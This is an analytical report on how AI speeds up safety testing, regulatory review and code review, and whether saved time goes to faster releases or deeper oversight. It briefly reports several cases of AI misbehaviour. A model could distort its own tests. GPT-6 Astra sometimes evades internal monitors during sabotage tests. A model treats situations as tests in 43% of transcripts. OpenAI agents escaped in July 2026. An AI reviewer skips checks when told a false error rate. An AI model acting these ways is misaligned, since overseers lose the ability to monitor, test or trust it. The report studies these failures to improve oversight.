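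The comparison between six months of testing for GPT-4 and a few days for o3 is rough, because testers probably had to invent many of their methods for GPT-4 and could reuse them for o3. Some of the drop may therefore not have weakened the testing. But running tests faster does not replace the time people need to explore a new model, because an automated test will usually miss a fault that nobody thought to test for. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* says that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

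METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also had little time with o3. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task) and that more effort would probably bring out higher performance. If so, the short test understated what o3 could do. OpenAI's later *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that the company gives outside testers early versions of models and versions with fewer safeguards, and gives some testers access to the model's written reasoning. This access makes testing time more useful without extending it.

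In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with the model) that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tests it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic noted that a model with bad goals could use this access to distort its own tests, but did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of such goals. It also warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

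Anthropic did not say how many hours the model saved, but its account suggests that the help went largely towards finishing on time. Two months later, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, review the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.7. The published review again noted time pressure and some unexplained results.

Faster tests may also stop being informative. If a test is saturated, meaning that models already score near its maximum, running it in an hour instead of a week saves time but adds almost no information. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one of Anthropic's cyberattack benchmarks, so that benchmark can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. Anthropic also had score thresholds below which it could rule out that a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff's impressions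 and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully do that job with the tools available then or soon after. In September, Anthropic classed a test of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test seemed saturated and partly because it used simulated people.

Developers have also used AI to make checks that people could hardly make by hand. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI judge score transcripts of its automated behaviour tests together with readouts of the model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found the model treating the situation as a test, and letting this shape a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This check goes deeper than reading the model's answers, and its results are a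 reason to trust the other tests less. cheema complains that Anthropic did little to estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

OpenAI's clearest use of automation for deeper checks came after its agents escaped in July 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also used AI attackers to look for weaknesses and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It slowed some of its own work as well, pausing internal work that did not yet comply with the new safeguards and requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, then go through a period of restricted use.

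A serious accident and a dangerous new model prompted these measures, so they don't show how OpenAI would use saved time in a year without such events. The measures may not have produced a net gain in safety either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers tell it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Nineteen days after release, OpenAI also corrected Astra's results on a health test that it had misconfigured, a small mistake of a kind that a safety margin helps people catch.

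OpenAI and Anthropic therefore use AI both to test faster and to test more. To find out how they divide the time saved, outsiders would need to know how many days and staff hours went into each release before and after automation. Developers don't routinely publish these figures.

### Drug and nuclear regulators

In May and June 2025, the FDA mostly promised that AI would speed up its work. Commissioner Martin Makary said in May that AI would cut busywork and had great promise for accelerating the review of new therapies. In June, the FDA introduced Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, and said employees were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans, shorten scientific evaluations and identify the most important sites to inspect. The last of these uses could improve oversight without making any approval quicker.

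The FDA's evidence came from individual tasks. One official said AI let him do in minutes what used to take three days. Saving three days once in a ten-month review would shorten it by about 1%, so the effect on approval times depends on how many such tasks a review contains and whether other work has to wait for them. Reviewers also need time to check the output. FDA employees told CNN in July 2025 that the agency's AI tool, Elsa, sometimes cited studies that did not exist.

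If approvals become faster, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to Elsa. The month Elsa launched, the FDA also announced vouchers that promised selected companies a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12, with teams of experts meeting to decide together. These vouchers could shorten the average approval time on their own. A useful study would compare similar applications reviewed with and without AI, and count the problems reviewers found as well as the days they took.

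In nuclear licensing, the government ordered faster decisions before anyone could know how much time AI would save. An executive order of May 2025 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, to set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on building and operating a new reactor and one year for decisions on keeping an existing reactor running. The order also called for caps on the hourly fees the NRC can collect, so a slow review may cost the agency money, much as missed deadlines could cost the FDA. The NRC therefore has a strong reason to use any time AI saves to meet the deadlines, though it could still examine an application more closely if it had time left over.

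Much of the early work on AI in nuclear licensing was meant to help applicants. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, said it would use Microsoft's AI to draft the engineering and safety reports that companies need for a permit or licence. Such a tool can save applicants months of writing and get the documents to the NRC sooner, but NRC staff still have to decide whether the reactor is safe.

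These agencies' plans show that officials want faster decisions, but they don't show whether AI has made reviews shallower or deeper. That is hard to measure at the NRC too, because the deadlines changed at about the same time as the tools.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have better data because a colleague normally reviews each change before it becomes part of a program, and the system records who reviewed it and what they wrote. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used these records to study a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal for engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed within a year. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools.

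He et al. studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. By April 2026 the average active developer proposed 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute an increase of about 46% to AI use, though the size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use it.

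The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes as before, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The load per reviewer roughly doubled, and the company handed much of the checking to AI.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
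| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes that no human reviewed grew more than their share did. If the share rose from 11% to 32% while total volume tripled, the number grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and reviewers handled the extra work by approving about twice as many changes without comment.

Careful review did not get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first code to acceptance. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all changes peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because fewer changes received careful review. An AI regulator's average approval time could fall in the same way even if its careful reviews got no faster.

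He and his colleagues nevertheless found no sudden drop in quality. Developers can revert a change that causes trouble, which means undoing it with another change. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly across the company and did not rise when developers adopted AI.

The slight fall in reverts is evidence against a full offset, at least per change. AI review should have caught some faults, while the large increase in new code and less thorough human review should have let others through. But nobody knows how far reverts would have fallen if the company had added AI review and kept its old pace. If they would have fallen by 30% and actually fell by 5%, 83% of the benefit was still lost.

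The result also depends on whether failures are counted per change or per month. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.8 times as many changes a month as without AI and 1.4 times as many reverts. Each change was therefore less likely to be a revert, but the company had more failures every month. This may be a worthwhile trade-off for a company that can undo a bad change in minutes. It would be worse for an AI regulator if some failures were irreversible.

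Reverts also undercount faults, because developers revert only the faults they notice and may repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, faster than changes overall, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. In the week after completing an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to fix something, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. None of this measures rare disasters, code that gradually becomes harder to maintain, or how many people still understand how the program works.

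One enthusiastic company with unlimited AI budgets is not typical, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a related pattern in public code from 224 organisations. These organisations work on AI, so the finding is more relevant to AI safety. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and that share held steady. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, though weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. It fell below 30% among "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation. But people reviewed only about 50% of this group's changes in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI can explain only part of the low rate.

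Giving reviewers AI does not necessarily lighten their workload. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews than those who did not. Overloaded teams may be the first to adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit. Even so, the finding is evidence against the idea that reviewers now have plenty of spare time. Some companies have stopped trying to keep up with reviews. StrongDM, for example, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code.

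### When applicants use AI too

At the software company, a manager demanded more output, but an agency's workload can grow without anyone deciding to go faster, because AI also makes it easier to apply. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If filings stayed at that level, AI would have to cut the time examiners spend on each application by 63% to keep their total workload from rising. Examiners would then have no extra time for deeper checks or earlier decisions.

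One month is too short to establish a trend, and other causes may have contributed. But arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, has had a similar problem for longer. In 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, after a surge that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month. Naito also cites a study of more than two million papers in which researchers who adopted AI writing tools increased their output by 24 to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background.

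Review quality can suffer when reviewers have to handle more submissions in the same time. Naito points to research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners had not become more willing to accept bad patents, so this differs from risk compensation among drivers. An agency can likewise lose its safety margin even if its officials remain as cautious as before.

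Naito explains the problem with a simple condition. If V is the number of submissions, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the total time reviewers have, proper review is possible only when

V × L ≤ C

Suppose reviewers can currently handle s times the load they have, and the load grows by a fraction g each year while their capacity stays fixed. They run out of time after

ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g) years

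where ln is the natural logarithm. With twice the capacity they need and a load that grows by 30% a year, they run out after 2.6 years. A tool that doubles their capacity again buys another 2.6 years. If the load instead grew by only 15% a year from the start, the original capacity would last five years.

This explains why limits on submissions, like arXiv's, can do more than a one-time improvement in productivity. But the calculation assumes that AI gives reviewers a single boost, and the tools may keep improving. If capacity grows as fast as the load, reviewers who start with spare time never run out of it. Naito doubts that AI can make capacity grow that fast where a person must answer for each decision, because that person would still have to check the AI's verdict. He also calls the model an uncalibrated hypothesis, so the years in these examples illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast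 when any agency will be overwhelmed.

Naito's argument applies to systems that anyone can submit to. A regulator of advanced AI would have far fewer applicants, since only a handful of companies can build the most capable models. But each company can still release more models and versions, with more evidence about each one. Within four weeks of publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added appendices on two more GPT-6 models and on Dots, its always-on agents. An agency that planned its staffing around one major release would have had three more systems to consider.

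## Which parts of oversight does AI not speed up?

Suppose an agency needs 100 reviewer-days to review one model. Running tests and reading documents take 60 of them. The other 40 go to judgment, which means weighing the evidence and making a decision that people will have to answer for. The agency has just enough staff to finish one review before the next model arrives. AI then makes testing and reading ten times faster, so they take six reviewer-days. Judgment still takes 40, so a review takes 46 reviewer-days, and the same staff can review about 2.2 models in the time one used to take.

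A government impressed by the tenfold speedup in testing might let companies release models ten times as often. Each model would then get 10 reviewer-days. Testing would use six of them, leaving four for judgment that used to take 40.

| Pace of releases | Reviewer-days per model | Left after testing | Spare after 40 days of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 94 | 54 |
| 1.5 times | 67 | 61 | 21 |
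| 2.2 times | 46 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 times | 10 | 4 | 36 too few |

Even at 2.2 times the old pace, the agency has no spare capacity. Its reviewers are all still busy every day, and there are now more than twice as many new models that could go wrong. If one behaves oddly, a reviewer has to drop another review to look into it.

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the general form. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

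1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 10, the factor is 2.17. If testing took no time, the factor would be only 2.5, because the 40 days of judgment would remain.

The gap between the two kinds of speed-up can be large. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the law to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that AI could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But an expert takes 404 minutes to do a typical task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. If an expert reviews every output, the work can become at most about 3.7 times faster, even if the AI produces perfect drafts instantly.

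The 40 days in the example are an assumption. AI might shorten judgment by organising the evidence, or lengthen it because somebody has to check the AI's work. If checking adds ten days, a review takes 56 days and the speed-up falls to 1.8. An agency can't easily predict the checking time from the accuracy of its tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

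### Do people catch AI's mistakes?

When AI writes the test report, reviewers must notice its errors to weigh the evidence properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had an error that the checks missed in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors. Those who missed an error were usually unaware that anything was wrong, and in 34 of these 43 cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

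People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, so this doesn't prove that more time would have helped the others find it. A recent visible failure may have briefly made people more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, reviewers whose AI tools rarely fail visibly will be poorly prepared for a hidden failure.

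Doctors also miss errors when they review many AI drafts. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed the drafts were trustworthy. This was a simulation, and doctors may take more care when a real patient will read the reply.

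Training people to use AI does not seem to stop its errors from misleading them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes. Half of them could consult ChatGPT's ordinary advice, while the others could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with the ordinary advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better alone.

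Experience only partly protects reviewers from bad AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a real product, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to bad advice than of how often it would mislead them in practice.

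*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure by asking 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Half of the images had a ten-second limit. AI made the estimates more accurate on average. But in 7% of the assisted estimates, bad advice led a specialist to abandon a correct judgment about whether the sample was above 25%, the level needed for DNA sequencing. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it increased the average size of the resulting errors from 19 to 28 percentage points.

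In the same experiment, bad advice turned 38 correct judgments about the 25% threshold into wrong ones, while good advice corrected 29. A tool can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still make judgments about a threshold worse. An AI regulator that approves or rejects models at a threshold should test its tools on borderline cases as well as typical ones.

### Why better AI may not mean fewer errors

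Reviewers who check less because their AI has improved may be acting quite sensibly. In Lijo's model, a reviewer wants to minimise the total time lost to checking, repairs and missed errors. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the best time to spend checking each draft is

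κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Below the error rate q†, checking isn't worth the time. Suppose κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. If 10% of the AI's drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each draft for 12.3 minutes. If a better AI makes errors in only 2% of drafts, the reviewer should check each one for 4.3 minutes. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error.

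This is an offset of 100%. The better AI saves eight minutes of checking but prevents no errors, and that remains true until the AI is so good that the reviewer stops checking. A reviewer who thinks missed errors are more harmful will let fewer through, because a higher c lowers q†, but will also use any improvement in the AI to save time.

In the model, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can let through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through in 40 briefs. When they gave a rate of 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Instructing it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. Lijo tested only one AI model, with the costs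 written into its instructions, so the result is little evidence about how people behave, but it suggests that an agency could not avoid the problem simply by replacing human reviewers with AI.

An agency may also fail to notice that its reviews are getting worse. Naito points out that institutions see only the errors they catch. Suppose a year's submissions contain ten errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, so they find six and miss four. If the workload then doubles, bringing 20 errors, and reviewers catch only 30%, they miss 14, but the agency's records still show six errors caught.

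*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers find them. Planted errors seem the better test, because a tool that really helps may also shorten review times. Agencies would need to keep testing as volume grows. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight saturating faster than people can intervene.

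### Notice, hearings and appeals

People outside the agency need time too. A decision is legitimate when officials make it through lawful procedure, public participation and accountability. Agencies usually give notice of what they propose, hear the people it affects, publish their reasons and allow an appeal. AI can draft the notice and the reasons, and sort thousands of comments. But the people affected still have to learn of the proposal, work out what it means for them, perhaps consult an expert, and agree on a response with their colleagues or members. An appeal also takes time because someone independent has to consider the case afresh.

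Hiring more staff can shorten a review, but it does little to shorten notice periods, hearings or the time allowed for appeals. Suppose that a review takes 100 reviewer-days without AI, so five reviewers finish it in four weeks, and that notice, a hearing and the time for an appeal take another eight. If AI cuts the review to about two weeks, the whole process takes about ten weeks instead of 12, which is only about a sixth shorter.

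These eight weeks delay each release, but they don't directly limit the number of releases, because several models can go through the procedure at once. Outsiders' attention may be the tighter limit. If releases become ten times as frequent, the same few university groups and charities will have ten times as many cases to follow, and most cases may get no serious objection. Appeals also become much less useful if a company replaces its model every month, because the model would be gone before the eight-week procedure ended.

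An agency could reduce the burden by holding one long hearing on the standard that a class of models must meet, and then applying the standard quickly to each model. This seems sensible for routine updates, but it works less well for a model with a new kind of ability, because nobody at the original hearing had a chance to argue about that ability.

How the public sees AI's role also matters. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich on decisions in public administration. Participants saw decisions by AI as less legitimate than decisions by people. They were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers, but consistently rejected decisions that AI made alone. The same review cites a study in Thailand in which trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government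 overall, so better tools may do little to increase trust in an agency that people already distrust.

The German result favours AI-assisted oversight, provided that officials still decide. But participants judged the arrangement as the researchers described it. If an official approves AI's recommendations without reading them, the public may accept the decision only because it misunderstands how the agency made it. Opinions may also have changed since 2020 as people have become used to AI. Public acceptance is only part of legitimacy, since people can accept an unlawful decision.

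Legitimacy can affect safety directly. An agency may have to withdraw a model that millions of people use, and that will be harder if the company and its customers think the decision was arbitrary. Outsiders who object may also know about a danger that the agency missed.

### Harms that take months to appear

Some evidence about a model doesn't exist until people have used it for a while. Wide use quickly reveals harms that are rare but immediate. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations may appear on the first day of a popular product, and AI monitoring can help find that conversation among the rest. Other harms develop slowly, and having more users doesn't shorten the time they take. Users may gradually lose a skill or come to depend on the model, and criminals may need months to learn how to exploit it. Simulations can help, but only if their designers already know roughly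 how months of use will affect people.

Suppose that the first signs of a harm appear six months after release. If companies release one model a year, the agency learns about the harm before it approves the next model. If they release one a month, the agency approves at least five more models before it learns about the harm, and all of them may have the same fault. This can happen even if AI makes every pre-release test faster and better.

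Finding a harm is also only the first step in dealing with it. Suppose an agency takes three weeks to notice a problem and one to decide what to do, and hospitals and companies take another four to switch to a different model. If AI monitoring cuts the first three weeks to a day, the total falls from eight weeks to a little over five. Restoring a system also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes. If an AI agent has sent money to the wrong people, going back to an earlier version of the agent won't return it. Before accepting faster deployment, an agency should therefore know how long it takes to withdraw a model, ideally from practice.

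Showing that an AI reviewer rarely makes mistakes can also take a long time. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule that to be 95% confident an error rate is below q, you have to check about 3/q cases and find no errors. For an error rate of 1%, that means about 300 cases, which would take an agency that reviews seven models a year more than 40 years. Using old cases and planted errors can make this much faster, but these mostly represent known faults.

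### Mistakes that AI systems share

An agency could use one AI to check another, but the benefit depends on how many mistakes they share. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 10 of 100 faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only about 1 fault. If they miss 7 of the same faults, adding the second reviewer reduces missed faults only from 10 to 7.

An AI overseer may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. They may have learned from much of the same text, and if one company built both, the same mistaken assumption may have affected their training. The risk is greatest when a model helps to evaluate itself, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

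The evidence so far comes mostly from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The points that two AI reviewers raised overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. This suggests that a second AI adds less new information than a second person would, but it doesn't measure shared mistakes, because many of the overlapping points may have been correct.

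*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence for combining different AI systems. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake.

Omissions are a problem in medicine too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges of AI-written clinical notes had particular trouble noticing missing information. Five kinds of remedy, including different prompts and several votes per note, did not fix this. People may not share this weakness. In the study of replies to patients by Biro and colleagues, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That rate is low, but human reviewers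 may still catch some omissions that every AI misses.

A safety case can mislead even if everything in it is true, because it can leave out a test that went badly or a danger that nobody considered. A developer that wants a favourable verdict may also find it safer to omit a result than to falsify one. An AI summary may not mention what is missing, so reviewers should ask what ought to be in a safety case before they read it.

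Agencies can limit the damage from shared mistakes by keeping some ordinary review of cases where AI finds nothing wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. When AI detected fewer errors, 17 jurisdictions met their accuracy target with AI-only review and 25 met it with a combination of AI and ordinary review. When AI detected every error of the kinds it could recognise, 21 met the target with AI-only review and 27 with the combination. Under the combination, cases that AI had flagged got no ordinary review afterwards, so nobody else would catch an error that the person handling the flag failed to correct.

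### How AI could improve oversight itself

AI can improve judgment as well as save time, so the argument so far has been too pessimistic. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone and then with an AI that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong ones. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), specialists adopted an AI error and did worse as a result in only 0.2% of cases.

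AI also finds problems that people miss. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. The checker was a useful addition to other checks, but it would be a poor replacement for them because it found only 60% of the errors that the researchers planted in a separate test. About a quarter of the points that AI reviewers raised about the Nature-family papers were not raised by any human reviewer. But quality varies widely. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught 57 to 73% of subtle planted errors, while the weakest caught under 5%.

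In Lijo's model, AI can make oversight safer as well as faster by making errors easier to find. If κ falls from five minutes to one, q† falls from 0.85% to 0.17%, and only a fifth as many errors get through. An agency that wants safety should therefore prefer tools that help people check a conclusion over tools that only produce better conclusions.

Such tools can still mislead. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the AI's citations seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on AI more, largely when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

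Better judgment may also take longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care but took about two minutes longer per case, by Lijo's figures. An agency can't assume that the same tool will both improve its decisions and free its staff to make more of them.

*AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone. This is a serious argument for cutting human judgment from questions with a known right answer, like the diagnoses in the trial. But there is no known right answer to how much risk a country should accept from a new model, and somebody whom the public can hold responsible has to decide.

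AI might also widen participation. It could put a safety case into plain language, help a small charity write a strong objection, and let officials consider every comment instead of a sample. This is plausible, but so far it is supported more by argument than by evidence. The same tools would also let companies and campaigners flood an agency with comments.

Delay is useful if somebody uses the time to examine the model, prepare an objection or watch for early signs of harm, but slowness alone is no reason to protect a procedure. If a file sits on a desk for three weeks waiting for a signature, the agency may lose nothing by signing it sooner. Suppose half of the 40 days in the original example are waste of this kind. Cutting them would shorten a review to 26 days, and the agency could handle 3.8 times as many models as before. To handle ten times as many, it would have to cut the 40 days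 to four.

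## How much of the gain should go to speed, and under what rule?

In the reviewer-day example, AI let an agency review 2.2 times as many models. The agency could let companies release 2.2 times as many, keep the old pace and examine each model more closely, or allow a little more speed and keep the rest of the time as a safety margin. The right split depends on how much is lost by waiting and what people would do with the time. The choice of rule also matters because some rules automatically turn the whole gain into speed.

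### What delay costs

Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, even a few months of delay would lead to many deaths. But patients benefit once doctors and scientists can use a model, and a rule can allow that immediately while making the developer wait before using it to build a stronger one. The medical argument therefore mostly supports early access to finished models, although some cures may need models that don't exist yet.

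A country that delays could also lose its lead over a rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from using American algorithms and training on the output of American models. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei says US labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

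Going faster protects a lead only if rivals can't steal the results. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so China might get a superhuman system right after a US company built one. A country that slowed down while improving its security might end up with a larger lead. That is speculative, but companies can use extra time to improve security. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The number doesn't show how serious the issues were.

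On these estimates, the United States could slow down alone for about a year. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He reads Amodei as more hopeful about what one country can do. Whoever is right, a country that can slow down for only a year needs to get as much safety as possible out of each month. That is a reason to improve oversight and to be careful about using the improvement to justify faster deployment.

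### State hazard and step hazard

Delay also carries risk, because existing AI systems can cause harm while everyone waits for the next ones. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state hazard, the monthly risk from having AI at a given level of capability, from step hazard, the risk from each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) make a similar distinction between risk that builds up with time and risk that builds up with progress.

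Suppose a company will make ten advances, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each month its AI is in use adds another 0.2%. The total risk is about 11% if the ten advances take 10 months, about 13% if they take 20, and about 17% if they take 40. The advances contribute the same risk in each case, so the difference comes from the number of months the AI is in use.

Slowing down therefore raises the total risk unless somebody uses the time to make AI safer. Gan proves this for a constant limit on capability research, assuming that safety research achieves nothing. With the same assumption, in his numerical scenario, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Forcing companies to use older models for AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come late, when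 the models in use are the most dangerous.

An early pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it. In the same scenario, computing power keeps growing during a 12-month pause, so the lab later passes through the dangerous levels faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. But Gan assumes that the hazard of each step depends only on how far capability advances. If rushing makes each advance riskier, a possibility Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider, the catch-up could add risk instead. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence also lists a buildup of unused computing power as one way a pause can backfire.

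Stronger models usually bring more state hazard, which weakens it as a reason for speed. In Gan's scenario, the first model carries a state hazard of about 0.2% a month. Without safety work, the last model would have about a 94% chance of causing a catastrophe within a month. Hurrying from the first model to the last makes sense only if the last is much safer by then or if reaching it ends the danger, perhaps because it can help people control later systems.

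Bostrom's 2026 paper treats a month of waiting as worthwhile if the safety work done in that month removes more future risk than the month itself adds. Better oversight is a reason to wait longer when it makes the month more productive, by showing researchers which problems are real, or less dangerous, by catching misbehaviour in models already in use. It favours speed when it has already removed most of the future risk, because more waiting can then remove only a little more.

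### What happens to each rule when oversight improves

The AI Futures Project describes four ways to pace US companies:

- The government could pause improvements to frontier models, for example by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
- It could set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish.
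- It could let companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier.
- It could set a risk ceiling, such as an existential risk of 1% per company per month, based on the estimates of outside assessors.

Better oversight changes nothing during a pause, but it may end the pause sooner. The group regards a pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under another rule.

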